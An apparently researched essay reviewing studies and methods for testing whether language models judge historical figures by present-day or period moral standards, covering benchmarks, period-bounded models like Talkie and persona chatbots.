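A model's verdict on Jefferson may simply copy the commentary in its training text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the facsimile problem, a term from Haas and colleagues for the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, reports that Haas's team wants tests with questions that models have never seen.

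One way to test historical verdicts is to invent a planter who resembles Jefferson and compare the model's verdicts on the two men. Any difference shows the effect of Jefferson's name, which includes both his achievements and what has been written about him. The invented planter can't have written a famous declaration, or the model will recognise him as Jefferson. A compromise is to use an obscure real person from a county court record. His circumstances are real and few people have written about him, though it is hard to rule out that a local historian's web page about him was in the training text.

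A model can still repeat memorised verdicts about a practice when the person's name is changed. Almost everything written recently about slavery condemns it, whoever the slaveholder was. Using less familiar practices reduces this problem. Medieval English law, for example, punished forestalling, which meant buying goods on their way to market to resell them at a higher price. Few modern writers have judged forestallers morally, but a model may also know less about what people thought of them at the time.

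Researchers choose cases where the two standards disagree, so a *w* from these cases doesn't show how often ordinary users receive anachronistic answers. *Time Machine Experiments* has a similar limitation, because its twelve topics are contested and the two models it compares take opposite sides on ten of them. It warns readers not to treat the results as an estimate for moral topics in general.

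### The reasons behind a verdict

Two models can give a slaveholder the same score, one because of what he did to the people he held and the other because everyone now rejects slavery. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations concentrate on matching human verdicts and may not adequately test the moral reasoning that real use requires. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) also object to tests that point out the morally relevant features in advance, as a prompt does when it includes "although this was legal at the time". A more informative prompt would mention the date among other details and leave the model to bring up the law on its own.

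A researcher could record whether each answer appeals to the harm done, to present-day opinion, to the opinion of the time or to what the person could have known. Appeals to harm are especially important because harm is a reason that applies both in the person's time and today, so a verdict based on it is not a moral anachronism.

Coding reasons is less reliable than it sounds. In the Reddit study, two people sorted 100 free-form answers into five kinds of verdict and agreed on 66.1% of them. With only two categories, depending on whether the answer blamed the narrator, they agreed on 88.7%. The study also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

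*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected from chance. Kappa was 0.57 with five categories and 0.76 with two, so a few broad categories are safer than many fine ones. Scores for the quality of moral reasoning are also open to dispute. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, challenge the pessimistic conclusions of recent work, including a large study that scored models' answers against rubrics written by people.

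Models can also reach verdicts similar to people's while attributing different motives to the person judged. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five models with two samples of people. All of them read about a doctor who discovers a colleague's fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it. Most models ranked the doctor's character much as people did. However, all five models rated the doctor who reported the fraud as more concerned with helping others than the one who stayed silent, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, but people did not. People also saw more hostility in the doctor who reported it, while the models' ratings of hostility showed little or no consistent increase.

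A model could similarly blame a slaveholder of 1790 about as much as people do, but attribute his conduct to greed where they attribute it to custom, or the reverse. A test should therefore also include ratings of his motives. Correlations can mislead too. In Wu and Dreher's results, one model's character ratings correlated at 0.92 with people's across the four versions of the story, although the model rated silence and going to the newspapers almost identically. Model and human verdicts on historical cases could correlate just as strongly even if the model made no distinction between 1790 and today.

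The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict, a concern raised by Wu and Dreher and also by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. Researchers can test a stated reason by changing the facts it relies on. If a model excuses a planter because nobody around him objected to slavery, they can add to the prompt that Quakers in his county had petitioned against it. If the verdict stays the same, that suggests the lack of objectors had little to do with it.

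### Refusals and two-sided answers

Some answers contain no clear verdict, and scoring them in the middle of the scale produces false results. Suppose a model declines to judge both the slaveholder and the moneylender, and the researcher records each refusal as a 5. These invented scores give *w* = 4/7 and *d* = 0, as if the model relied mainly on the era standard and had no leniency. The murder check may not catch the mistake, because the same model could still condemn murder with a score of 9, as the formula predicts.

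Researchers should count refusals separately and report how common they are at each date. A neutral answer can be a reasoned position rather than an evasion. In the study of kidney patients, 67.6% of people gave the organ to the patient without the harmful habit, while most models favored choosing at random. The models' written reasoning usually acknowledged the other patient's responsibility but discounted it for the sake of fairness. A refusal to judge a Bronze Age chief could also rest on a reason, perhaps one like Williams's.

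Two-sided answers often contain two statements that a researcher can score separately. For example, "This was a grave wrong by today's standards, though most free people accepted it then" contains a verdict by today's standards and a report of the era's views. Averaging the two into a 5 or 6 would wrongly record the answer as a mixture of standards.

Forcing the model to choose a number or an option avoids these problems but may change the verdict. In a case from Haas's team quoted in UAB Reporter, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same questions when the format changed between multiple choice and a short open reply. In the Reddit study, two ways of asking for a structured verdict produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. Researchers should therefore estimate *w* separately for each format, including the plain open question that users are most likely to type.

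## Which standard do current models apply when they judge historical figures?

No published study appears to have tested this directly. A direct test would change only the date of an act and compare current models' verdicts, both for practices that people once accepted and now condemn and for the reverse. Sauter and Schirmer, for example, did not vary the date in their dilemmas. *Time Machine Experiments* had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, complete sentences about contested conduct, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. That sentence has no date, so the answer shows only the model's present view.

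The closest evidence comes from studies of other questions. Models' descriptions of political figures reflect present-day outlooks that differ between countries and companies. When models are asked for a principle, however, their answers tend to put the context of the time first.

### How 19 models described almost 4,000 people

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) ran the largest of these studies, *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*. The journal *npj Artificial Intelligence* has since published it, as Dolan (2026) reports in *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*. The study covers 3,991 politically important people from a database of people with Wikipedia biographies. Just over half were politicians or soldiers, and the rest included activists, diplomats, judges and writers.

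Buyl and colleagues first gave a model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", without hinting that they were interested in morality. They then opened a new conversation, showed the same model its description, said that "someone" had written it, and asked what the writer probably thought of Snowden. The model had to choose one of five answers, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own description of Snowden "neutral".

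The researchers chose this indirect method partly because models often refused when asked directly, in trials with 200 of the names, to evaluate each person "from a moral perspective". The ratings therefore measure the attitude a description conveys, not a verdict the model states. This is reasonable to measure because many users ask a chatbot who someone was without asking whether that person was good.

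Each model answered in whichever of the six official United Nations languages it supports, giving 77 combinations of model and language and about 307,000 answers. Buyl and colleagues discarded roughly one answer in six, mostly because the description didn't match the person's Wikipedia summary or the model had refused. They also had GPT-4 label each person with political tags, such as support for human rights or for central planning, to compare the average ratings of people with the same tag.

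The study has no results for Jefferson or for any inquisitor. Buyl and colleagues left out everyone born before 1850 and everyone who died before 1920, because they wanted people whose ideologies still matter in politics. Today's norms and the standards of the era could still give different judgments of people within those dates. A politician born in 1860 could have opposed votes for women when many of his colleagues did, and Churchill, born in 1874, could have defended the British Empire among people who took it for granted. The published comparisons group people by their politics, but the data are public, so another researcher could regroup them by date of birth.

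### More than one present standard

The ratings varied with the language of the question. In English, French and Spanish, the models were relatively favourable to people tagged for human rights, equality, minority groups and environmentalism. In Russian they were more critical of the West, and in Chinese they were more favourable to people who supported China.

Buyl and colleagues found the widest gap in ratings between American companies' models answering in English and Chinese companies' models answering in Chinese. The people the American models rated much higher were mainly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated much higher were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

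Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people with progressive social values, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to people who stood for national sovereignty and central authority. The Anthropic and OpenAI models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. In China, Alibaba's model was more favourable to people who supported disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's was more favourable to advocates of central planning.

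There is no single present standard for a model to apply, because standards differ between societies and a model that answers in six languages judges from several of them. Suppose a Chinese-language answer is mild about Mao Zedong. A researcher who took the present standard from American surveys might conclude that the model had applied the norms of the 1950s, when it had only applied norms common in China now. *P* in the weighting formula therefore has to come from the same model in the same language.

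Some of the variation reflects how models use the scale. Answers in Arabic and Chinese were more positive overall, and human survey respondents in East Asia show a similar tendency. Buyl and colleagues therefore focused on which people and tags each group rated relatively high or low. There was also some agreement across languages, with every combination of model and language rating Nicholas Winton, who helped bring Jewish children out of Prague before the Second World War, "very positive".

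Buyl and colleagues did not try to find the cause of the differences, because most companies publish too little about how they build their models. In *It's the humans, not the data*, Bladon (2026) attributes geopolitical bias to post-training and concludes that the language of the prompt amplifies it. If the same is true of judgments about historical figures, the standard a model applies may depend more on the people who post-trained it than on its pretraining data.

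*Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) uses a design closer to the one needed to test which era's standards models apply. It gives models two conflicting national accounts of the same historical event and asks them to evaluate both. A researcher could instead pair accounts from two periods, such as a Bristol merchant's description of the slave trade in 1700 and a present-day historian's. Both accounts would have to contain the same facts in similar prose, or the model might favor one because it is better informed or sounds more modern.

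### Why the ratings can't separate the two standards

In the study by Buyl and colleagues, each person gets one rating for a whole life, so the rating alone may not show which standard a model applied. For example, as American president, Woodrow Wilson helped to found the League of Nations, and his administration segregated black and white employees in government offices. If a model's description of him is rated "positive", the model may have judged segregation by the norms of white Americans in 1913, condemned it by today's norms but given the League more weight, or left it out.

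Mentioning what people believed at the time can also affect the rating. If a description says that most white Americans of Wilson's day accepted segregation, the model may mistake this statement about public opinion for sympathy toward him in the second step. The study also includes no present-day politician who did the same things, so it can't show what difference the date made.

A description can favour one side even when all its facts are right. For *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (2026), Shu, Karell and colleagues had 1,912 Americans read summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others accurate ones by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants then answered questions about related issues today, such as when strikes are appropriate, and Shu and colleagues scored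 the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). The average was 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary summaries and 3.47 after Wikipedia's.

The difference is small and was not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. It also concerns readers' opinions about the present, not the model's verdict on the strikers. Still, it suggests that a model can lean towards one side through emphasis alone. Recording only explicit verdicts would miss this, but the two-step method could detect it.

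A single answer can be weak evidence of which standard a model applies. *An Investigation into Value Misalignment in LLM-Generated Texts for Cultural Heritage* (2025) describes a model that was asked to evaluate the removal of a Confederate general's statue. The model treated the removal only as a step towards racial justice and left out other views. Its answer reflects a present-day outlook, but it is not anachronistic because the removal is also a present-day act. The answer does not show how the model would have judged the general himself, and it is only one example, chosen to illustrate a fault.

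Admiration is also weak evidence of which standard a model applies. Archer and Matheson's account of admiration separates whether someone lived up to an ideal from whether his acts were wrong. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found in *Democratic or Authoritarian?* that models often name authoritarian figures as role models, even when the subject isn't politics. A model that does this may not excuse what those figures did. It could hold up Napoleon as an example of good generalship and still condemn him for restoring slavery in the French colonies.

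### Six models on the principle

The AI vendor Opper asked six models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro) whether historical figures should be "judged primarily within the context of their time", and all six chose "somewhat agree". In a second poll, Opper asked whether such figures should be judged "primarily by modern ethical standards", and all six chose "somewhat disagree". The two results are consistent, so the models were not just agreeing with whatever the question proposed.

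The models' unanimity is weaker evidence than it seems. Opper describes both results as the outcome of a discussion. In the second poll, the models had read each other's answers, and Gemini changed its answer from "fully disagree" to match the other five. Sonar Pro also searched the web and cited historians, so its vote partly repeats their views. Buyl and colleagues avoided this kind of question because models' answers can change with the wording. The vendor's web page is useful here only as an illustration.

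Even if the votes were stable, the phrase "within the context of their time" would be ambiguous. It could mean applying the era standard, or applying one standard to every period while allowing for what people could have known, as Blame Relativism does, or understanding people before judging them, as Bartram recommends. GPT-5.4's answer, "contextual judgment first, moral judgment second", seems closest to Bartram's view. Kimi K2.5's answer was that people could know slavery was wrong even in ancient times, which would leave Rosen's ancient slaveholder with little excuse.

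In the first poll, Grok answered that outright modern condemnation of Jefferson was "simplistic and ahistorical" because the movement against slavery was still young in his time. In the second, it answered that his slaveholding was wrong. Both answers can be true if the first is about blame and the second is about the act, but Grok's answers didn't include that distinction.

The models' examples are also all cases where the past looks worse by today's standard: slavery, colonialism, genocide and unequal treatment of women. None involves someone who looks better today than he did to his contemporaries, such as the Florentine who lent money at interest in 1300. A model that put the era's standard first would have to judge him harshly. The principle the six models endorsed may therefore be closer to leniency with exceptions for atrocities.

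A researcher could fairly easily compare each model's stated principle with its verdicts by asking for the principle in one conversation and, in others, asking the model to judge the moneylender and a Virginia planter of 1790. If a model's stated principle puts context first but the model clears the moneylender and condemns the planter, the principle predicts its verdicts poorly.

### What developers' rules imply

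The published rules developers use in training support different answers. Anthropic's passage on equal treatment and OpenAI's passage on forced labour would probably lead a model to condemn slaveholders of any century. OpenAI's rule about representing significant viewpoints could instead lead it to withhold judgement.

The rule about viewpoints does not specify whether a viewpoint has to be significant today or in the period being judged. In 1790 both slavery and the death penalty had defenders and critics. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria had published a famous attack on the death penalty in 1764. Today almost nobody defends slavery, but people still disagree about the death penalty. If the viewpoint has to be significant today, a model that follows the rule will condemn a slaveholder of 1790 but present both sides on a hangman of the same year. If it has to have been significant in 1790,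 the model should present both sides in each case.

The first reading is more natural for a chatbot with present-day users. It makes a neutrality rule depend indirectly on the present standard, because today's disagreements determine which historical questions count as open. A two-sided answer about a historical figure may then show only that people disagree about the matter today.

Tijl De Bie, who led the study of 19 models with Buyl, told Dolan that neutrality "cannot even be defined, let alone achieved". A model can present several viewpoints, he said, but it still has to choose what to emphasise. If a model answers a question about Jefferson with three sentences on the planters and one on the people he enslaved, it has made such a choice, even if it never calls anyone right or wrong.

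### When a model softens the facts

An answer can also sound lenient because it leaves out what happened. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) collected 500 contested events of the twentieth and twenty-first centuries from 45 countries and regions, and paired a mainstream account of each with a distorted one that a government or political movement had promoted. In 1957, for example, a tank of nuclear waste exploded at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union and contaminated villages across the Urals. Soviet officials said nothing or called it a small industrial accident.

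Ortu and colleagues asked five small or medium-sized models to write about every event in eleven formats, including a textbook chapter, a museum label and a social media post. Three other models judged whether each text was closer to the mainstream account. The table shows how often a majority judged that a text was not closer to that account, first for neutral requests and then for requests that explicitly asked for the distorted version.

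| Model | Not factual, neutral request | Not factual, distortion requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 31.6% | 96.9% |

After neutral requests, the models rarely presented the distorted version as true. More often, they softened or omitted the worst facts. This accounted for 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, or about 6% of its responses to neutral requests. Ortu and colleagues give the examples of calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict" and a state-caused famine "agricultural difficulties". Grok-3-mini most often failed by treating the two accounts as equally valid.

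Softening the facts is different from applying a lenient moral standard. An answer can give the full death toll of a famine and still be lenient, by arguing that local officials could not have known better. Another might call the officials criminals but give an inaccurate account that leaves out most of the deaths. Calling the famine "agricultural difficulties" applies no moral standard, but a reader who believes that description will blame the government less.

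The norms of the time do not explain most of this softening either. The distorted accounts mostly deny or minimize the facts, and a government that thought its conduct acceptable would have had less reason to do that. A government that hides a nuclear accident, for example, presumably expects people to be angry about it.

With older practices, facts and norms are harder to separate. Slaveholders often claimed that the people they held were well treated and content. A model that repeated this as fact would be making a factual error rooted in the slaveholders' moral outlook. Researchers can separate the two by stating the facts in the prompt, including the whippings and the sale of children, and then asking for a verdict. If the verdict becomes severe, the model had sounded lenient because facts were missing. If it stays mild, the cause is more likely the model's moral standard or a general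 leniency towards the past.

The failure rates are approximate. The three judging models agreed about 78% of the time, and their majority matched the human majority on 86% of a sample of 30 texts. No professional historians took part. The count also includes mistakes unrelated to softening. For example, one prompt was for a museum label about a significant Soviet industrial accident of 1957 but didn't name Kyshtym, and the model invented a burst dam. The debate format requires arguments on both sides, so some of the "false balance" there comes from following the instructions. Larger and newer models may also make fewer of these errors.

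The format of the request also affected the results. Social media posts, museum labels, debate arguments and commemorative speeches produced the most failures, while fact checks and textbook chapters were among the most accurate. A model could therefore seem lenient towards Churchill in an anniversary speech and severe in a fact check while applying the same moral standard. Models also complied with nearly all requests for distortion, but a defence of a conqueror written on request shows that the model follows instructions, and gives little evidence of what it would say if the user had simply asked about him.

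## Can a model say what people of an earlier era thought right and wrong?

A model can apply an era's standard only if it can state that standard. The simplest way to get this statement, called an era report, is to ask directly, as in "What did most free Virginians think of slavery in 1790?" Many people instead ask a model to answer as someone from the period, which creates a prompted persona. Researchers have also built period-bounded models, and they seem to have tested these and personas more than era reports. Their tests have rarely used moral questions.

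### Personas with modern consciences

In 2023 the chat app Historical Figures drew attention because its characters regretted their own deeds. Bunk's *AI Chatbot Mimics Anyone in History* reports that the app, made by the software engineer Sidhant Chadda, promised conversations with more than 20,000 people from the past and portrayed dictators and Nazis as sorry for their crimes. The Forward's *Artificial intelligence chat app lets you talk to virtual high-ranking Nazis* reports that Nazis who never repented in life apologised for the Holocaust in the app.

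Futurism quotes the app's version of Jefferson Davis, president of the slaveholding Confederacy, as saying, "No, I do not support slavery." The app's Andrew Jackson, who owned almost 100 people at the height of his presidency, claimed to have treated everyone fairly whatever their race. These answers give both men views that are common today but that they did not hold.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the app's Heinrich Himmler and Joseph Goebbels instead denied having any part in the Holocaust. An apology attributes modern morals to the man and a denial misstates what he did, so neither shows the user how he justified it.

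The app's answers are weak evidence that the model behind the app lacked the facts. Futurism links them to guardrails, which keep a model from producing things like racist abuse. A model with guardrails may be unable to defend slavery in the first person but still able to report in the third person that Davis defended it. Tests of whether a model can state an era's standard should therefore use both forms.

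The Theodore Roosevelt Presidential Library's *The Living Library* (2026) describes a system, developed with Microsoft, that lets visitors search the library's collection and talk to an avatar of Roosevelt. The library considers attributing to a real person words he never said the most serious risk, and *The Living Library* lists it as unresolved. Other institutions can copy the search tool, which returns real documents, and leave out the avatar.

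### Why a prompt may not be enough

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens tested whether prompting could make a modern model write like someone from the early twentieth century (*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, 2025). They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the year of each, and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, trained to guess when a text was published, dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century.

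Giving GPT-4o more sample passages didn't bring the dates guessed for its text closer to those guessed for real period prose. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of dates was 0.31 with one passage and 0.35 with twenty. It was 0.006 for GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914.

Fine-tuning worked much better, at least on this measure. A smaller version of GPT-4o, fine-tuned on about 2,000 passages from the period, reached 0.002, so the automated judge could hardly distinguish its writing from real period text.

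Expert readers could often tell a real period passage from answers written by language models. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently a century ago. One explained the disease beriberi as a fungal infection, and others described non-European places in racial generalisations. They showed expert readers four unlabelled answers to the same question and asked which one came from the period. The readers chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model 30%, GPT-4o 10% and the small model without fine-tuning 4%. Random guessing would have given each 25%.

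An earlier attempt, in which experts judged each answer by itself, had gone badly. The experts agreed on whether an answer was plausible for 1914 in 79.4% of cases, a kappa of only 0.55. One question they faced was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Even scholars of a period can be unsure what its prejudices sounded like. In a later study, two humanities scholars mistook about 40% of genuine Victorian excerpts for machine writing (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, *TIMECAPSULE*, 2026).

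A prompt may also fail to keep out later knowledge. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to answer as if they knew nothing after a certain date. They tested whether this kept out later facts, later meanings of words, and later knowledge that affects an answer only through cause and effect. *Time Machine Experiments* cites this work and notes that prompts are least reliable at keeping out the last kind.

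Suppose a prompt sets the date at June 1914 and asks whether a family should tour Belgium in August. A model might advise against the trip without ever mentioning the war. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts based on recall reduce such failures compared with asking for a direct answer or for step-by-step reasoning, with the largest gains on questions of this type.

These tests concern knowledge of the world. Moral hindsight could affect a model's answers in the same way, and it would be harder to notice because moral attitudes can't be dated the way events can. A model playing someone from 1850 might never mention the American Civil War and still write as if slavery's defenders knew they were wrong.

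### Chronologic and its two ways of scoring

Commercial models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. The evidence comes from *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), for which the researchers wrote 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. They took nearly all the correct answers from 187 texts of the period, including diaries, trial records, textbooks and novels. They avoided famous authors, whose words a model might have memorised, and sought out writers who are less often heard, such as a formerly enslaved man and people published in Bombay and Tokyo.

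Every question describes who is supposed to be answering, which allows for disagreement among people of the same era. In one question, the model has to say how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as an Indian nationalist historian would have in 1922. The historian credited Indians, but a British government report of 1882 credited Macaulay, so the test uses a passage from that report as a wrong answer.

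Underwood and Qiu's team scored the models in two ways. Likelihood scoring compares the probability a model gives to the real period answer with the probabilities it gives to several wrong ones. This method works for models whose probabilities researchers can read. In free generation, the model writes its own answer and another model judges it.

For 520 of the simpler questions, a written answer passes if the judge rates it at least as good as the real one. The other 346 get partial credit. The judge compares the new answer with each real and wrong answer in turn, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the wins and losses into a strength *θ* for each answer:

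*P*(answer *i* beats answer *j*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*θᵢ* − *θⱼ*)))

The score depends on the gap between the new answer's strength and the average strength of the real answers. An answer that matches that average gets 90 out of 100.

In one question, the model has to write as a US Army engineer in 1861 and explain whether rifled cannon will replace smooth-bore ones. The two real answers have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, an average of about 2.87. GPT-4o's answer had a strength of −1.65, so it scored about 16 points. It ended by suggesting that both types would coexist until rifled guns matured, and Underwood and colleagues think this probably lowered its score because it reflected too much knowledge of the future. A model writing as someone in 1850 would make the same mistake if it expressed certainty that slavery would soon end.

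The table shows the scores of some of the models. Gap-filling means supplying a missing phrase or sentence, and writing means composing a short passage or a line of dialogue. Talkie is a period-bounded model trained on text from before 1931. The modern Talkie has the same design but was trained on text from today's web.

| Model | Likelihood: gap-filling | Likelihood: writing | Likelihood: knowledge | Free: gap-filling | Free: writing | Free: knowledge |
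|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base version | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 |
| Talkie, chat version | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| Modern Talkie, base version | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | – | – | – | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | – | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

Talkie leads on likelihood because it was trained on text from the period, so it gives real period answers a high probability. Models trained mostly on recent text often give a wrong answer in modern prose a higher probability than a real one in old prose, and some did worse than guessing. The comparison with the modern Talkie is especially useful because the two models differ mainly in their training text.

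Free generation requires other abilities, because the model has to understand a complicated instruction, work out what the supposed writer would think, and produce a coherent passage. Talkie struggled even to fill gaps. Large commercial models can follow the instructions and reason about the period before they answer, and GPT-6 Astra's style was usually within about four years of the requested date. Prompting for period style failed with GPT-4o but now largely works.

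When the team gave GPT-5.4 the wrong description of the supposed writer for each question, its writing score fell from 68.0 to 54.3. So the model was adjusting its answers to the writer's social position, not just writing generic old prose.

Models recognise a poor answer more easily than they avoid writing one. When reasoning models were shown one of their own low-scoring answers beside the real one, they picked the real one between 71% and 84% of the time. A model whose persona misrepresents a Victorian may therefore be able to identify the mistake if asked.

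The judges are Claude models, so the test can't yet fairly evaluate Anthropic's models. Six human readers agreed with the partial-credit rankings on 68.9% of pairs, about as often as they agreed with each other. A ten-point lead in writing means only that a reader would prefer the higher-scoring model's answer about 55% of the time.

### How much of Chronologic is about morals?

Very little of the benchmark directly tests knowledge of past moral views. None of its eight question types asks for a moral judgment, and it has no separate score for moral content. Some questions come close, such as those asking for dialogue that depends on how young people spoke to their parents. But a model could do well by writing convincingly about cannon, women's sleeves and lathes, without representing what people of 1861 thought about slavery.

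Underwood and colleagues found that the best models still exaggerate the features of old prose that differ most from present-day social norms. For instance, when the models invent Victorian dialogue, the women can become overly pious.

Newer models can exaggerate how much the past differed from the present, whereas the app that had Jefferson Davis opposing slavery understated the difference. Exaggerating it also distorts verdicts. A model that represents all Victorian fathers as harsh may excuse a cruel one as typical, or condemn a whole society for the conduct of a few.

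The same method could measure moral norms. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking statements of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring the probability a model assigns to each one as the supposed date, country or type of book changes. A statement such as "a lady does not travel alone" might be probable in a manual but improbable in a novel of the same year. None of the models they tested scored well enough on likelihood to do this reliably.

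### What a period-bounded model has learned

A period-bounded model avoids some of these problems because its training text contains much less later opinion. Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026, has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It learned from 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. TypewriterLM, which Luo and colleagues built from text of 1700 to 1913, is about half Talkie's size.

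These models extrapolate from what people published and libraries kept, so their answers are evidence of an era's writing. Many people published nothing. Harvard's library supplied almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text. In the corpus that Grigorian and Yaghoobian collected for TimeCapsule, a model covering 1800 to 1875, 37% of the documents are parliamentary or legal, and male pronouns outnumber female ones five to one.

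In the invented society described earlier, 46% of all people condemn slavery but only 10% of free people do. If only free people published, a model trained on their books would learn a rate of condemnation close to 10%.

Most old text reaches a model through optical character recognition, software that turns images of pages into letters but often splits or garbles words. Newer AI systems read pages better, but they can insert modern facts into an old text, so Talkie's makers used conventional software.

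Later text also gets into the training data. Talkie could name the American president of 1936. TypewriterLM leaked information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced the leak to library records that date a journal by the year its first volume appeared, so volumes printed decades later passed their filter.

Such leaks are rare when the question is about events. Even by a lenient standard, TypewriterLM and Talkie showed knowledge of fewer than 1% of the events after their cutoff dates. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may also have leaked, which is harder to detect because someone has to draw out specific opinions and judge them. Naming a later president is clearly an error, but if a model with a 1913 cutoff defends equal pay for women, the view might come from a later book or from a campaigner of the time.

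Chat training can also introduce modern views. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues allowed an answer into TypewriterLM's chat training only if nearly every word in it came from a single old passage. A current model still helped write the questions, which people then checked for modern knowledge.

These models are also weak at recalling facts and at reasoning. TypewriterLM gave the right year and some correct details for only 6.2% of well-known events before its cutoff, and Talkie for 34.5%. On a multiple-choice test of difficult school science, TypewriterLM scored 27.9%, not far above guessing.

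Part of the weakness comes from the tests' wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday situations in older English, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0% but still scored much higher. A period-bounded model's strange answer to a moral question may therefore reflect the period's outlook or a failure of reasoning.

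### The historians' objection to Talkie

Polay, Farr and Jack, doctoral students in history and computer science, sharply criticize Talkie in *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026), published on the website Active History. When they asked Talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it answered that it would not, because Black and white people should be kept separate. They also quote it calling women intellectually inferior to men.

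They object that a casual user will mistake such answers for what everyone believed in 1930. In their view, the answers represent mainly the white elite, whose writing fills the archives. Talkie's makers chose text that was easy to obtain, and the training data seems to leave out handwritten sources and other languages. Historians have spent decades recovering the lives of enslaved and Indigenous people from colonial ledgers and oral traditions, but a model trained on printed English can draw on little of that work.

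One of them, Chloë Farr, met two of Talkie's makers five months before its release. She asked what they would include and how they would acknowledge the gaps, and reports that they showed only vague interest. The release post lists these problems as limitations and future work.

Polay and colleagues want the makers to publish the training data and to design such models together with historians and archivists. They also want a better warning on Talkie's website, which hides some answers behind a notice that they may be inappropriate. The notice could instead explain that an answer is incomplete and reflects a narrow view of the past. That would be an improvement, because readers would know whose opinion they were getting.

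Polay and colleagues' complaint about missing guardrails is less convincing. Talkie's makers said that guardrails would bias the model, and Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of texts had already biased it. That is a fair reply, but guardrails would add a second distortion without correcting the first. A Talkie trained to reject segregation could end up like the Jefferson Davis who opposed slavery. Grigorian and Yaghoobian deliberately left the prejudices in TimeCapsule, arguing that removing them would falsify the historical record.

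Polay and colleagues attribute these views largely to a white elite. That is also a claim about what people of that era thought, and their essay doesn't give evidence of how many people held the views. Many white Americans outside the elite supported segregation too. An opinion recorded in a biased archive can still have been common, but the archive alone can't show how common it was.

### Twelve moral questions for 1930 and today

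Opinion polls offer a partial check, and *Time Machine Experiments* used them to choose and test a set of moral questions. The researchers started with about 420 survey questions, many from old Gallup polls, and added 44 from the General Social Survey, an American survey whose relevant questions begin in 1972. To choose those 44, they looked in each subject for the question on which opinion had changed most.

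They then removed questions that a model of 1930 couldn't answer or that didn't ask for a moral evaluation. For example, they dropped a question about whether smoking causes lung cancer because it asks for a fact. They reworded a question about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation to ask about teaching children of different races together. Of the 41 questions left, they picked eight from Gallup and four from the General Social Survey.

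The final twelve cover

- paid work by married women, women in high political office, contraception and abortion;
- sex before marriage, same-sex relations, interracial marriage and the employment of an openly gay teacher;
- the death penalty, euthanasia, the physical punishment of children and police permits for buying guns.

The researchers rewrote each question as an unfinished sentence, as in the example of the married woman with a paid job. Small changes in wording affected the answers. Talkie completed "for a woman to end a pregnancy" as if it meant giving birth, so the researchers added the word "deliberately". When the sentence continued with "because", Talkie tended to repeat its verdict as the reason, so they asked for a one-word judgment first and for the reason in a separate step.

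They collected 25 answers per question from each model and chose a representative one, giving priority to the most common position. Talkie's answers described the death penalty for murder as justifiable and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful", on the grounds that racial differences prevent harmony. The answer on marriage is closer to a prediction than a moral verdict, but it clearly implies disapproval.

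Talkie and GPT-5.5 gave opposite answers to ten of these contested questions. The researchers had chosen some of them because opinion had changed, and a set that included questions about theft, lying and cruelty to animals would presumably have produced more agreement.

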